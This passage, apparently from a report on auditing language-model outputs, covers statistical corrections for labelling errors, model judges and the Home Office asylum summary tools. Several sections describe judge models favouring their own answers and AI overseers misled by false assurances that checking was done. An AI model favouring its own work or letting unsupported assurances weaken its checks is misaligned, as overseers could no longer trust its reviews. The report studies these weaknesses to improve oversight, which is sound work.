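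Someone who wants a particular answer can distort the results much more by choosing the model and prompt that produce it. In 94% of the cases where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, found the same sensitivity in finance and political economy, where changing the model or the wording of the prompt altered the size, significance and even direction of the estimates. Researchers can limit this freedom by registering the model, prompt and test beforehand. A stricter option is to commit to a model that no company has released yet, so that nobody can try it out first.

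Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying ten prompts on the same 200 labelled texts and reporting the best score, which is probably partly due to luck. Fang and colleagues recommend splitting the labelled texts into three parts: 10–20% for writing prompts, 40–60% for choosing between them, and the remaining 20–30% used only once, to measure how well the chosen prompt performs.

### Errors that depend on the person described

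Error rates can easily differ between groups if the text reveals who wrote it or whom it describes. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested this with 19 models and more than 4 million judgements. In one experiment, the models answered 39 yes/no questions about people in 211 short biographies, with only the person's name changed between versions. All 19 models rated people with Asian names as self-disciplined less often than people with White names, by an average of 3 points.

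Most of the gaps were about that small, and only 116 of the 2,964 individual tests were significant. Dialect made a far bigger difference. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts, each with the same content in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. On average, the models rated the African American Vernacular English versions as professional in tone 77 points less often and as toxic 9 points more often.

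These experiments had no human labels, so they measure unequal treatment rather than error. "Professional tone" may mean standard English to many people, in which case part of the 77 points comes from the question. That doesn't explain the toxicity results, because the content was identical.

Törnberg warns that comparing a small sample with human labels is unlikely to reveal such effects. Reliably detecting a 3-point gap would take more than 4,000 labelled texts from each group if about half the labels are "yes". Swapping names takes much less work because it needs no human labels. An auditor can run thousands of pairs through the model and count how often the label changes.

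Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested summaries by swapping the gender in the care records of 617 older people in London and having models summarise a male and a female version of each. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences by gender on any measure. An organisation could have avoided this problem by testing both models and choosing Llama 3.

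Errors can also vary with less obvious characteristics. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) used language models to label interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and found that the models' mistakes varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed. Simpler classifiers trained on careful human labels made fewer errors and were less biased. They argue that anyone who has to collect human labels to check for bias might as well train a classifier on them. The argument was stronger in 2023, when the alternatives were ChatGPT and Llama 2.

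Still, the older method may be worse. US researchers often guess people's race from their surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. This tends to misclassify minorities in wealthier areas as White and makes racial gaps look too small. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), language-model labels gave more accurate estimates of the racial gaps in voter turnout and in living in a richer neighbourhood.

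### Correcting a total

Auditors can estimate the error in the model's total by checking a random sample, then adjust the total. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) is based on this idea and gives a confidence interval for the adjusted figure.

Let *M* be the model's label for a complaint, 1 or 0, and *H* the label that a human checker would give it. For every complaint, *H* = *M* + (*H* − *M*). The same is true of the averages:

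average *H* = average *M* + average (*H* − *M*)

The organisation knows the average of *M* exactly, because the model has labelled everything. It doesn't know the average difference between the human and model labels, but it can estimate this from a random sample.

Suppose a model flags 30% of 10,000 complaints as being about staff conduct. Auditors check 400 of the 10,000 at random and find that 8% of the 400 are false positives and 2% are misses. The difference *H* − *M* is −1 for a false positive, +1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so its average is −0.08 + 0.02 = −0.06. The corrected rate is 30% − 6% = 24%.

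The uncertainty has two sources, the sample of *n* audited complaints and the *N* complaints that the model labelled:

margin = 1.96 × √( var(*H* − *M*)/*n* + var(*M*)/*N* )

The variance of the differences is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and the variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.0964/400 + 0.21/10,000), or 3.2 points. (The second term treats the 10,000 complaints as a sample from a continuing flow. If only these 10,000 matter, it drops out and the margin is 3.0.)

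| | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 30% | ±0.9 |
| 400 human labels alone | 24% | ±4.2 |
| Model's labels, corrected | 24% | ±3.2 |

The uncorrected figure has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is centered on the wrong value. The corrected figure is more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, which would need about 700 checks to match that precision.

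The gain from using the model's labels depends on how often the model and the checkers disagree. If they disagreed on 25% of complaints instead of 10%, with the same net difference of 6 points, the margin of error would be 4.9 points and the organisation would do better to use the human labels alone. For rare categories, the model has to be very accurate. If 2% of complaints are about fraud and the model mislabels 3% of all complaints, the human labels alone again give a more precise estimate. Later versions of the method give the model's labels less weight when they help less.

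The correction moves the total towards the one the human checkers would have reached by checking every complaint, so any errors they share carry over into the corrected total.

Companies use a related formula that works from error rates. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026) describes how the job site estimates how common something is from the model's labels. Write sensitivity for the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity for the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone:

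true share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the complaints audit, sensitivity is 88/96 and specificity is 272/304, so the formula again gives a true share of 24%. Unlike prediction-powered inference, this formula also works with error rates from an earlier audit, but only if those rates still apply. If the model flags only 5% of complaints the following month, the formula with the old error rates gives a true share of about −7%. A negative share is impossible, so the error rates must have changed. But if the model had flagged 20%, the formula would have given a plausible 12% even if the error rates had changed.

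An auditor should sample a model's refusals as well as its answers. A model that labels people's race from their names may refuse to label ambiguous names. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) points out that such a model can score high accuracy on the easy names that remain, and that correcting with one set of error rates cannot remove the resulting bias. If refusals are more common in one group, that group's share of the labeled data shrinks before anyone measures accuracy.

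### Correcting comparisons

An overall correction doesn't fix a comparison between regions or a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with several factors at once. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) names two leading methods for such cases, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Design-based supervised learning gives each document an adjusted label. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, set out the formula:

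adjusted label = *g* + (*S*/π)(*H* − *g*)

Here *g* is a prediction of the human label, *S* is 1 if a person checked the document and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the document would be chosen for checking. The simplest choice for *g* is the language model's label. Design-based supervised learning instead trains a small statistical model on the checked documents to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information, such as the region.

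In the simplest version, using the same 10,000 complaints, each complaint had a 400 in 10,000 chance of being checked, so π is 0.04 and 1/π is 25. An unchecked complaint keeps the model's label. A false positive that the auditors found gets 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24, and a miss gets 0 + 25 × (1 − 0) = 25. These labels make no sense individually, but they add up to the corrected total. The model flagged 3,000 complaints, the 32 false positives subtract 800 and the 8 misses add 200, which leaves 2,400, or 24%. An analyst can then use the adjusted labels in a regression, and errors that are more common in one region will be corrected in that region.

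The method works even if the model is badly biased, but the auditor has to know π, each document's chance of selection, and no document can have a chance of zero. The chances can differ between documents. If the auditor checks 1 in 5 flagged complaints and 1 in 50 of the others, the weights are 5 and 50.

Ordinary output review doesn't meet this condition because the probability of selecting each output is unknown. Suppose reviewers pick 400 complaints that look doubtful, and errors are twice as common among these as among the rest. An analyst who treated them as a random sample would subtract 12 points instead of 6 and get 18% instead of 24%. Analysts sometimes estimate the selection probabilities afterwards, but the accuracy of the result then depends on their guess about why reviewers chose those outputs. It is much easier to have the software pick a few hundred outputs at random and record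 the probabilities.

Fang and colleagues list free software for these corrections. The Python package *ppi_py* corrects errors in the outcome of a regression, while the R package *dsl* also handles errors in the variables used to explain it.

Ludwig and colleagues found that adding corrected model labels often gave more precise estimates than the human labels alone. Results were less encouraging in the "LLM hacking" study. Corrections reduced false findings to about the normal 5%, but analyses with corrected labels missed real differences far more often than those with uncorrected labels, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model led to the fewest wrong conclusions, although about 20% were still wrong.

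I think that test put the corrections at a disadvantage, because the human labels could make up as much as 70% of a dataset, leaving little for the model to add. Wang and Li's human labels covered between about 3% and 11% of each dataset, closer to what an organisation with a large archive could label by hand. They tested three recent models on news sentences, online comments and protest reports. With yes/no labels and the simplest correction, the results for the comments and the protest reports were less accurate than the human labels alone. But when they kept the model's probabilities (say, 0.6 instead of "yes") and trained a small model to predict the human labels, the correction was more accurate than human labels alone in all nine comparisons. Organisations should therefore save the probabilities if their software provides them.

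Sometimes the results need no correction. The ranking in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* needed none because only 12 of the 1,428 cases checked were wrong.

### Missed cases in a regression

Auditors often check only the outputs the model has flagged, because there are fewer of them. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. A small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, and Farahat estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. The estimate was about 9% with the model's labels and about 15% after correction.

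Checking the jobs flagged as remote would have revealed almost no errors. The model flagged fewer than 1% of the jobs labelled on-site, and most of those turned out to be remote. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs that it caught. It tended to catch short advertisements that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once. Longer advertisements were usually for better-paid jobs, so each miss tended to distort the pay comparison twice, by removing a well-paid job from the remote group and adding it to the on-site group.

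Farahat tested this explanation by changing the labels. Removing the misses eliminated the bias, while removing the false positives left it unchanged. Keeping the same number of misses but choosing them at random removed about two-thirds of the bias, so which jobs the model missed mattered more than how many. More data would not have fixed the bias. In 200 samples redrawn at the size of the full dataset, the uncorrected 95% interval never contained the corrected value.

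Farahat's remedy is to sample both flagged and unflagged records within groups of similar jobs, and to hide the salary from the people reading them. When readers could see the salary, their judgements about remote work varied with pay about three times as steeply as when they couldn't, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Hiding the salary by deleting whole sentences about pay also removed the mention of remote work from 6–12% of advertisements.

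This result comes from one dataset and a model with 7 billion parameters, so a better model might miss far fewer jobs. Farahat shows that false positives, rather than misses, are the main problem when errors are random and the category is rare. An auditor can find out which kind of error matters more by reading both flagged and unflagged records in a small pilot.

### Stopping early

An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the sample size doesn't depend on the results. Auditors break this condition if, to avoid unnecessary checks, they look at the results after every 50 outputs and stop once they seem clear. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value is about 19% rather than 5%, and someone who hopes the tool will pass can stop when the results happen to look good.

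A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of intervals, one after each check, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines such a sequence with a rule for choosing which outputs to check. After a small random sample, the software sends people more of the outputs whose human labels it estimates will be hard to predict. Every output keeps some chance of selection, and the software records that chance and weights the labels accordingly, as in design-based supervised learning.

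On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, this method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. An auditor who gave up the freedom to stop at any time and fixed the sample size in advance would need at most about 385 random labels for an interval of the same width. The option to stop early is worth the extra labels when outputs keep arriving and a bad tool could do harm in the meantime. For a one-off audit of a finished dataset, fixing the sample size beforehand is simpler and takes fewer labels.

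### Correcting individual cases

After the correction, the organisation in the complaints example knows that about 24% of complaints concern staff conduct, that roughly 800 of the 3,000 flagged complaints were flagged wrongly, and that about 200 others should have been flagged but were not. But the auditors have identified only the 40 wrong labels in their sample. The other 960 or so are still in the files, and the adjusted labels of −24 and 25 don't help anyone decide what to do about a particular complaint.

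If the organisation investigates every flagged complaint, about 800 of those investigations will be unwarranted, even if the published total is accurate. Reading all 3,000 flagged complaints first could remove most of those errors. Finding the 200 missed complaints would mean reading the other 7,000, or about 35 for each one found. An organisation that acts on individual labels has to decide whether this extra reading is worth the effort, or give people a way to challenge their labels.

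## Can another model do the checking?

A model judge, which is a language model used to score or check another model's outputs, can search thousands of complaints for wrong labels in minutes, much faster than a person could. It can also cost far less. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), one stage of scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000–7,500 for human labellers. But the saving is worthwhile only if the judge catches the first model's errors, and judges often make the same errors.

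### How a model judge works

A judge's prompt usually contains a marking guide, the source text, the output and a request for a verdict. A prompt for checking a theme label might include the theme's definition, the consultation response, the label and an instruction to answer "correct" or "incorrect". The judge needs the complete source, just as a human reviewer does.

In its blind test of CAT's theme lists, the Department for Transport used a judge to decide which of CAT's themes matched those that people had written. Comparing 12 themes with 10 takes 120 decisions. The judge answered yes or no for each pair. Under the department's rubric, two themes matched if they expressed the same insight, even in different words. The team compared the verdicts with human labels and revised the prompt and the choice of model to improve agreement. The judge reached a macro F1 of 0.8, the average of its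 F1 scores for "match" and "no match".

That was probably good enough for the judge's everyday job, which was to let developers test each change to CAT without a new round of human comparisons. It is less reassuring for the published finding that CAT found 75% of the human themes. Suppose the judge wrongly says yes to 2% of pairs that don't match. A human theme that CAT missed still gets compared with all 12 of CAT's themes, so the chance of at least one false match is:

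1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 0.22

The score would then count about a fifth of the missed themes as found. Wrongly rejected matches lower the score, and a single F1 doesn't show which mistake is more common. The team also refined the judge by reviewing its verdicts on labelled data. If the 0.8 comes from the same data, it is probably slightly too high. A better validation would use human labels that weren't used in writing the prompt, and would report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

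### Why judges repeat mistakes

Suppose two models check the same false claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the share that each wrongly accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept:

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
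|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

With a correlation of 0.36, the judge accepts almost half of the first model's errors, even though it accepts only 20% of false claims overall. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 helps a little, but halving both error rates helps far more.

Those two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found across 15 open models, 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Shared error fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for mixed pairs. They measured this from the models' internal activity rather than their written answers, and with another way of reading that activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse. An organisation choosing a judge should therefore care more about how accurate it is than about who made it.

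Models probably share errors partly because they learn from much of the same text, but a vague marking guide can also mislead every judge in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judging models. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judge's confident errors, even when set to high effort, so passing difficult cases from one judge to another helped little. The paper suggests possible causes including overly literal reading, unwritten conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but its data couldn't show which were responsible.

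Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

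The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth depends on the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

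Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, because people often disagree about such sentences. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also old. But Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall on this dataset, and two other datasets gave similar numbers of effective votes.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that finds some shared errors without any human labels. The auditor gives two models a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the paper's example, two models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs and also accept the true one in 6 of those. The test reveals those 6 errors but misses the other 4, because both models consistently choose the wrong answer, which looks the same as agreement on the right one.

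### Do judges favour their own work?

An organisation might use the same model to write summaries and to judge them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this arrangement on medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names would offer little protection.

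Counting how often a judge picks its own answer is not enough to measure this bias, because that answer may be better. A judge may also pick its own wrong answer just because the question is difficult. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as the difference between how often a judge picks its own wrong answer and how often it picks a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

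In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know the source. This is probably because the judges scored selections, which have almost no style to recognise, whereas a medical answer keeps its author's style even without the author's name. But marking a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and marking it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

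*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) fits this explanation. Self-preference was stronger when judges recognised their own outputs, and on two benchmarks it grew with output length. Self-preference is therefore probably a bigger problem for summaries and reports than for theme labels. Using another model from the same family as the judge may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family.

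### Claims that the checking is already done

Many systems now supply an answer with an account of how the model reached it. A judge may read "I verified every requirement" and stop looking for errors. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this in 4,551 judgements by five models acting as overseers. The models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, using customer reviews as evidence.

In one task, the customer wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The correct recommendation was Le Sel, and the planted error was Chateau West, where a reviewer had complained about an $80 meal for two. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and changed only the accompanying account. Some overseers' prompts had none, while others had a short summary or a detailed walkthrough. The most elaborate version also included a claim that the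 low-price requirement, which Chateau West failed, had been rechecked.

The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors with every version. But they rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when given no account and 60% when given a detailed one. In the signal-detection terms used earlier for human reviewers, the overseers could still distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones, but they needed less evidence of an error before objecting.

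The effect varied between models. Qwen3-next-80b's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, increases small enough to be due to chance. Even the best overseer rejected more than a fifth of the correct work.

False alarms create work for people. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and staff recheck everything the overseer rejects, then at the average rates they would recheck about 450 outputs without the accounts and 640 with the detailed ones. Nearly all of the extra 190 would be correct.

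Part of the problem was that the prompt in these trials showed reviews without naming the restaurant they described. The models gave this as the reason for rejection in about 60% of the false alarms. Adding the restaurant's name cut Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%, but three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the accounts became more detailed.

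The review that exposed the error was always in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a convincing account could hide a less obvious mistake. *Trusting the Tool* comes closer to testing that. Eleven model configurations looked for security flaws in code, with notes from an analysis program. The researchers falsely stated in some notes that a missing safety check was present, and in others that an existing check was missing.

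False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. When the researchers had it check each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. This suggests that it could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check the claim during an ordinary audit.

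The two studies' results probably differ because the model had to find different things. A bad restaurant review is easy to see, whereas disproving an assurance about code means showing that something is missing. Checking a summary for omissions is more like the code audit. If a note says that an asylum summary includes every threat to the applicant's family, a model checking that claim has to search the whole interview for a threat the summary left out.

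A separate checking step may help. When deepseek-chat's prompt listed the claims that this step had refuted, its detection of real flaws despite false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on new code. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in a first test, but only from 38% to 45% on other functions, and the smaller gain could also be chance.

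Independent judges are still worth trying. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents worked together. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues think independent judges reading that evidence are among the controls that could have addressed most of the failures. However, nobody tested such judges on these cases, and a language model annotated the runs.

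### Deciding what a person reads

Even if a judge can't replace human review, it may help people choose which outputs to read. Triage makes this choice using automatic signals, such as a model's confidence, disagreement between models, a judge's verdict or a failed rule. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes selection by confidence as the dominant way to combine human and model labelling.

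Checking by another model works only if that model is less confident when it is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge model that rated its confidence from 1 to 5 agreed with people 92.8% of the time when it chose 5, and about as often as chance when it chose 2 or 3. A person could reasonably read only the less confident cases there, although the judge gave its top rating to just 69 items, which were probably easier than the rest.

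The Department for Transport hoped to use CAT's token probabilities, the probabilities that the model assigns to the words it produces, in a similar way. But the probabilities were close to 1 for every yes/no label that the department tested, including labels that human reviewers rejected. According to the department, the number measures how likely the model is to produce the word "True" after that prompt, not how likely the label is to be correct. A rule that sent people only the low-probability labels for review would have missed those errors.

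Token probabilities can be useful, and they improved Wang and Li's corrected estimates. A model's stated confidence can be informative for one model and worthless for another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Gemma's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 76 when it wrongly rejected one. Qwen's averages for the same two cases were about 95 and 94. An organisation has to check its own model's confidence against human labels before relying on a confidence threshold.

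For future work, the department suggests using disagreement between model runs instead. CAT assigns a theme when a majority of several runs choose it, so responses with a split vote could go to a person. The main weakness of this idea, as Kohli's results show, is that models can all agree on a wrong answer.

A judge's verdicts can also determine which cases people review first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrected two collections of logic problems, sends people the cases with unreadable, uncertain or negative verdicts first. They read the approved cases only if they have time. Another option, from *Double Triangle Annotation*, is to show people two conflicting model answers so that they don't have a single suggestion to accept. This should reduce anchoring, but it can't help when both models give the same wrong answer.

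### How much human review is enough?

How much people need to read depends on how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. In Kohli's data, the nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were correct, which leaves 29 errors. By a rough calculation, if people read the other 681 pairs and always answered correctly, overall accuracy would rise from 72% to about 97%. To reach 99%, they would also have to read around 210 of the unanimous cases, or about 890 pairs in total.

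Real reviewers also miss errors. If they corrected 70% of the errors among the 681 sentences without changing any correct answers, accuracy would reach only about 90%. The sentences were deliberately varied and often ambiguous, so reviewers would have much less to read on an easier task.

Low-risk cases still need a random check. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts confirmed 35 of the 40 extracted facts with the lowest model confidence, and all 24 in a random sample of the rest. The difference could be due to chance rather than successful triage, and by the rule of three, finding no errors in 24 facts is still consistent with an error rate as high as about 12%.

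People need fewer labels to estimate an overall error rate than to correct every case, and a model judge can reduce the number further. But Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the required human labels by more than half. An audit that would need 400 human labels without a judge would still need at least 200 with such a judge.

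The human labels also have to be reliable. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if reviewers make errors at an unknown rate, one label per output generally can't establish the model's accuracy. Some outputs need a second reviewer or an expert to settle disagreements. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) would let model ratings replace human ones only in low-stakes work with a clear definition of what to measure.

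### Rules, a judge and an analyst

South Korea's housing-guarantee system shows how an organisation can divide the work of checking. Under a *jeonse* lease, a tenant pays the landlord a large deposit and should get it back when the lease ends. A public institution guarantees repayment if the landlord defaults. *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that forecasts next month's default rate for each region and housing type, then uses a language model to write a report for an analyst.

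Separate software first fills in an "evidence card" with the forecast, recent rates, main risk factors, similar past cases and warnings about small samples. The language model turns these facts into prose but doesn't calculate the forecast or choose the evidence. Automatic checks compare the draft with the card.

| Layer | Errors it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Wrong direction of change, wrong or missing figures, wrong units, data from the wrong period, leftover drafting text |
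| Model judge | Claims about causes, policies or future events that the evidence doesn't support |
| Analyst | Irrelevant comparisons, misleading emphasis, a wrong conclusion about whether the case needs attention |

In one case, the forecast default rate for multi-family housing in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, was 23.71%, down 9.21 points from the recent rate of 32.92%. The system labels any fall of at least 3 points "Down", so a fixed rule can catch a draft with the label "Up". If a draft attributed the fall to a new government policy, the judge should flag the claim, because the card contains nothing about policy. Neither check would establish whether the area was safe. Its loan-to-value ratio, which measures the financial burden on the homes relative to their value, was still 87%, and lease prices were falling, so an analyst would have good reason to keep watching the area despite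 the "Down" label.

Kim and Hwang don't report how many errors each layer caught in use, so the table shows how duties are divided, not how well each layer works. The rules did reveal many errors in a test with eight language models and 24 synthetic cases. When the models wrote full reports from loosely organised data, only 70.8% of the reports gave the correct figures for the direction of change. That rose to 87.5% with the evidence card and 100% when the models also had a fixed outline. The share of reports that mentioned the most important period rose from 21.9% to 62.0% and then 90.6%. Much of the improvement therefore came from preventing errors before any checker saw the draft.

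The trial surveyed 51 analysts and other practitioners about one sample report, which they were not using for live decisions. About 90% agreed that the report was easy to check, and the same share supported a pilot. Only 62.7% agreed that it helped them spot errors or overstatements in the explanation, the lowest rating of any item. The survey did not measure how many errors they would have found.

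All these checks also leave the forecast itself untested. In a test on 246 past observations, the forecasting model identified 14 of the 25 with the highest default rates. A report on one of the 11 it missed could match its evidence card perfectly and still falsely reassure the analyst.

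## What happens to oversight and audit once a system is in daily use?

A pilot tests one version of a system on one set of cases, often with more people checking each output than at any later stage. After launch, the caseload grows and checking decreases, while the model, its instructions and the cases can all change. The Home Office's asylum tools show how quickly evidence from a pilot can become outdated.

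Caseworkers at the Home Office, which decides asylum claims in Britain, rely heavily on transcripts of interviews with applicants. These can run to 50 pages or more. One tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses the transcripts, and another, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions from the government's notes on conditions in other countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tools. With help from two MPs, it spent six months obtaining much of what the public now knows about how they have been used since the pilots.

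### The pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week rounds of testing for the summaries in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used summaries in the first round and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without them in each round. In total, the group with summaries logged 334 cases and the group without logged 95.

A technical specialist checked each summary before any caseworker saw it. The specialists removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without summaries. Transcript review took an average of 23 minutes less (32%) for caseworkers who had summaries, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

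The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the whole transcript to check it, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

To find out whether the tool affected decisions, the Home Office took a dip sample from both groups and scored the decisions in Calibre, its quality-assurance software. A similar proportion passed in each group, and none of the recorded reasons for failing a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office concluded that the summaries had made decisions neither better nor worse.

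That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The evaluation reports neither the number of decisions in the dip sample nor the proportion that passed. If about half passed in each group, the difference between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 11 points even if assessors had scored all 334 and 95 logged cases. With 40 decisions from each group, the margin would have been 22 points. Quality could therefore have seriously fallen or improved even though the results were "similar".

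The specialists' filter is a bigger problem. Caseworkers in the pilot saw only summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so the dip sample tested the tool and the specialists together. It could not show how the 9% of summaries that failed the check would have affected decisions.

Calibre's scores are also questionable. Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined them in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), a wider report on the quality of asylum decisions. Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office calculated 62% for the same period, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers are supposed to recheck the technical specialists' assessments, but some units had not done so. Where they did, only 28% of the scores for decisions were satisfactory in the year that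 included the pilot.

Open Rights Group's joint legal opinion from March 2026, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, also calls the Calibre test inadequate. The lawyers took it to mean that the two groups had reached the same outcomes equally often. They probably misread it, because the Home Office describes Calibre as a record of quality assessments. But the lawyers' main objection holds, because a caseworker who reads the transcript carefully can make a good decision despite a bad summary, and a caseworker with a perfect summary can still write a bad decision. To judge the summaries, someone has to compare them with the transcripts and count the important facts that are missing.

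The rest of the evidence came from the caseworkers, who logged their own times and knew whether they had a summary. Only 26 of the 60 in the first round answered the survey, and so few answered after the second that the Home Office left those replies out. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it contained the right amount of information. The widely quoted 23% who were "not fully confident" in the summaries would be six people.

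In 11 interviews, nobody thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions. Self-reports like these are good evidence of whether people like a tool and where it annoys them, but poor evidence of influence. Anchoring works without people noticing, and caseworkers can't report the effect of an omission they never learned about.

### From every summary to a sample

The Home Office gave the policy-search tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summaries tool in April 2026. A week before the second launch, an MP asked the minister responsible, Alex Norris, about error rates. Norris answered in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) with the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%, which were then about a year and a half old. On 27 April, the day the summaries went live, Norris wrote that the arrangements for evaluating them and collecting feedback were still "being set out".

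Specialists then checked 203 live summaries between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the results, which come from freedom of information requests.

| | Summaries | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first check | 139 | 68% |
| Failed the first check | 45 | 22% |
| Neither | 19 | 9% |
| Had a second check | 56 | 28% |
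| Failed the second check | 30 | 15% |

The figures do not show why 19 summaries neither passed nor failed. Illingworth says a summary goes to a second check if it fails or if the first reviewer flags it, so the 19 may have been flagged without failing. But the 45 failures and these 19 make 64, and only 56 summaries had a second check. The other eight may have been waiting for one. Excluding the 19 would raise the failure rate from 22% to 24%, and counting them all as failures would raise it to 32%.

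If the 203 were a random sample, the usual formula puts the first-check failure rate for all live summaries between about 17% and 28%.

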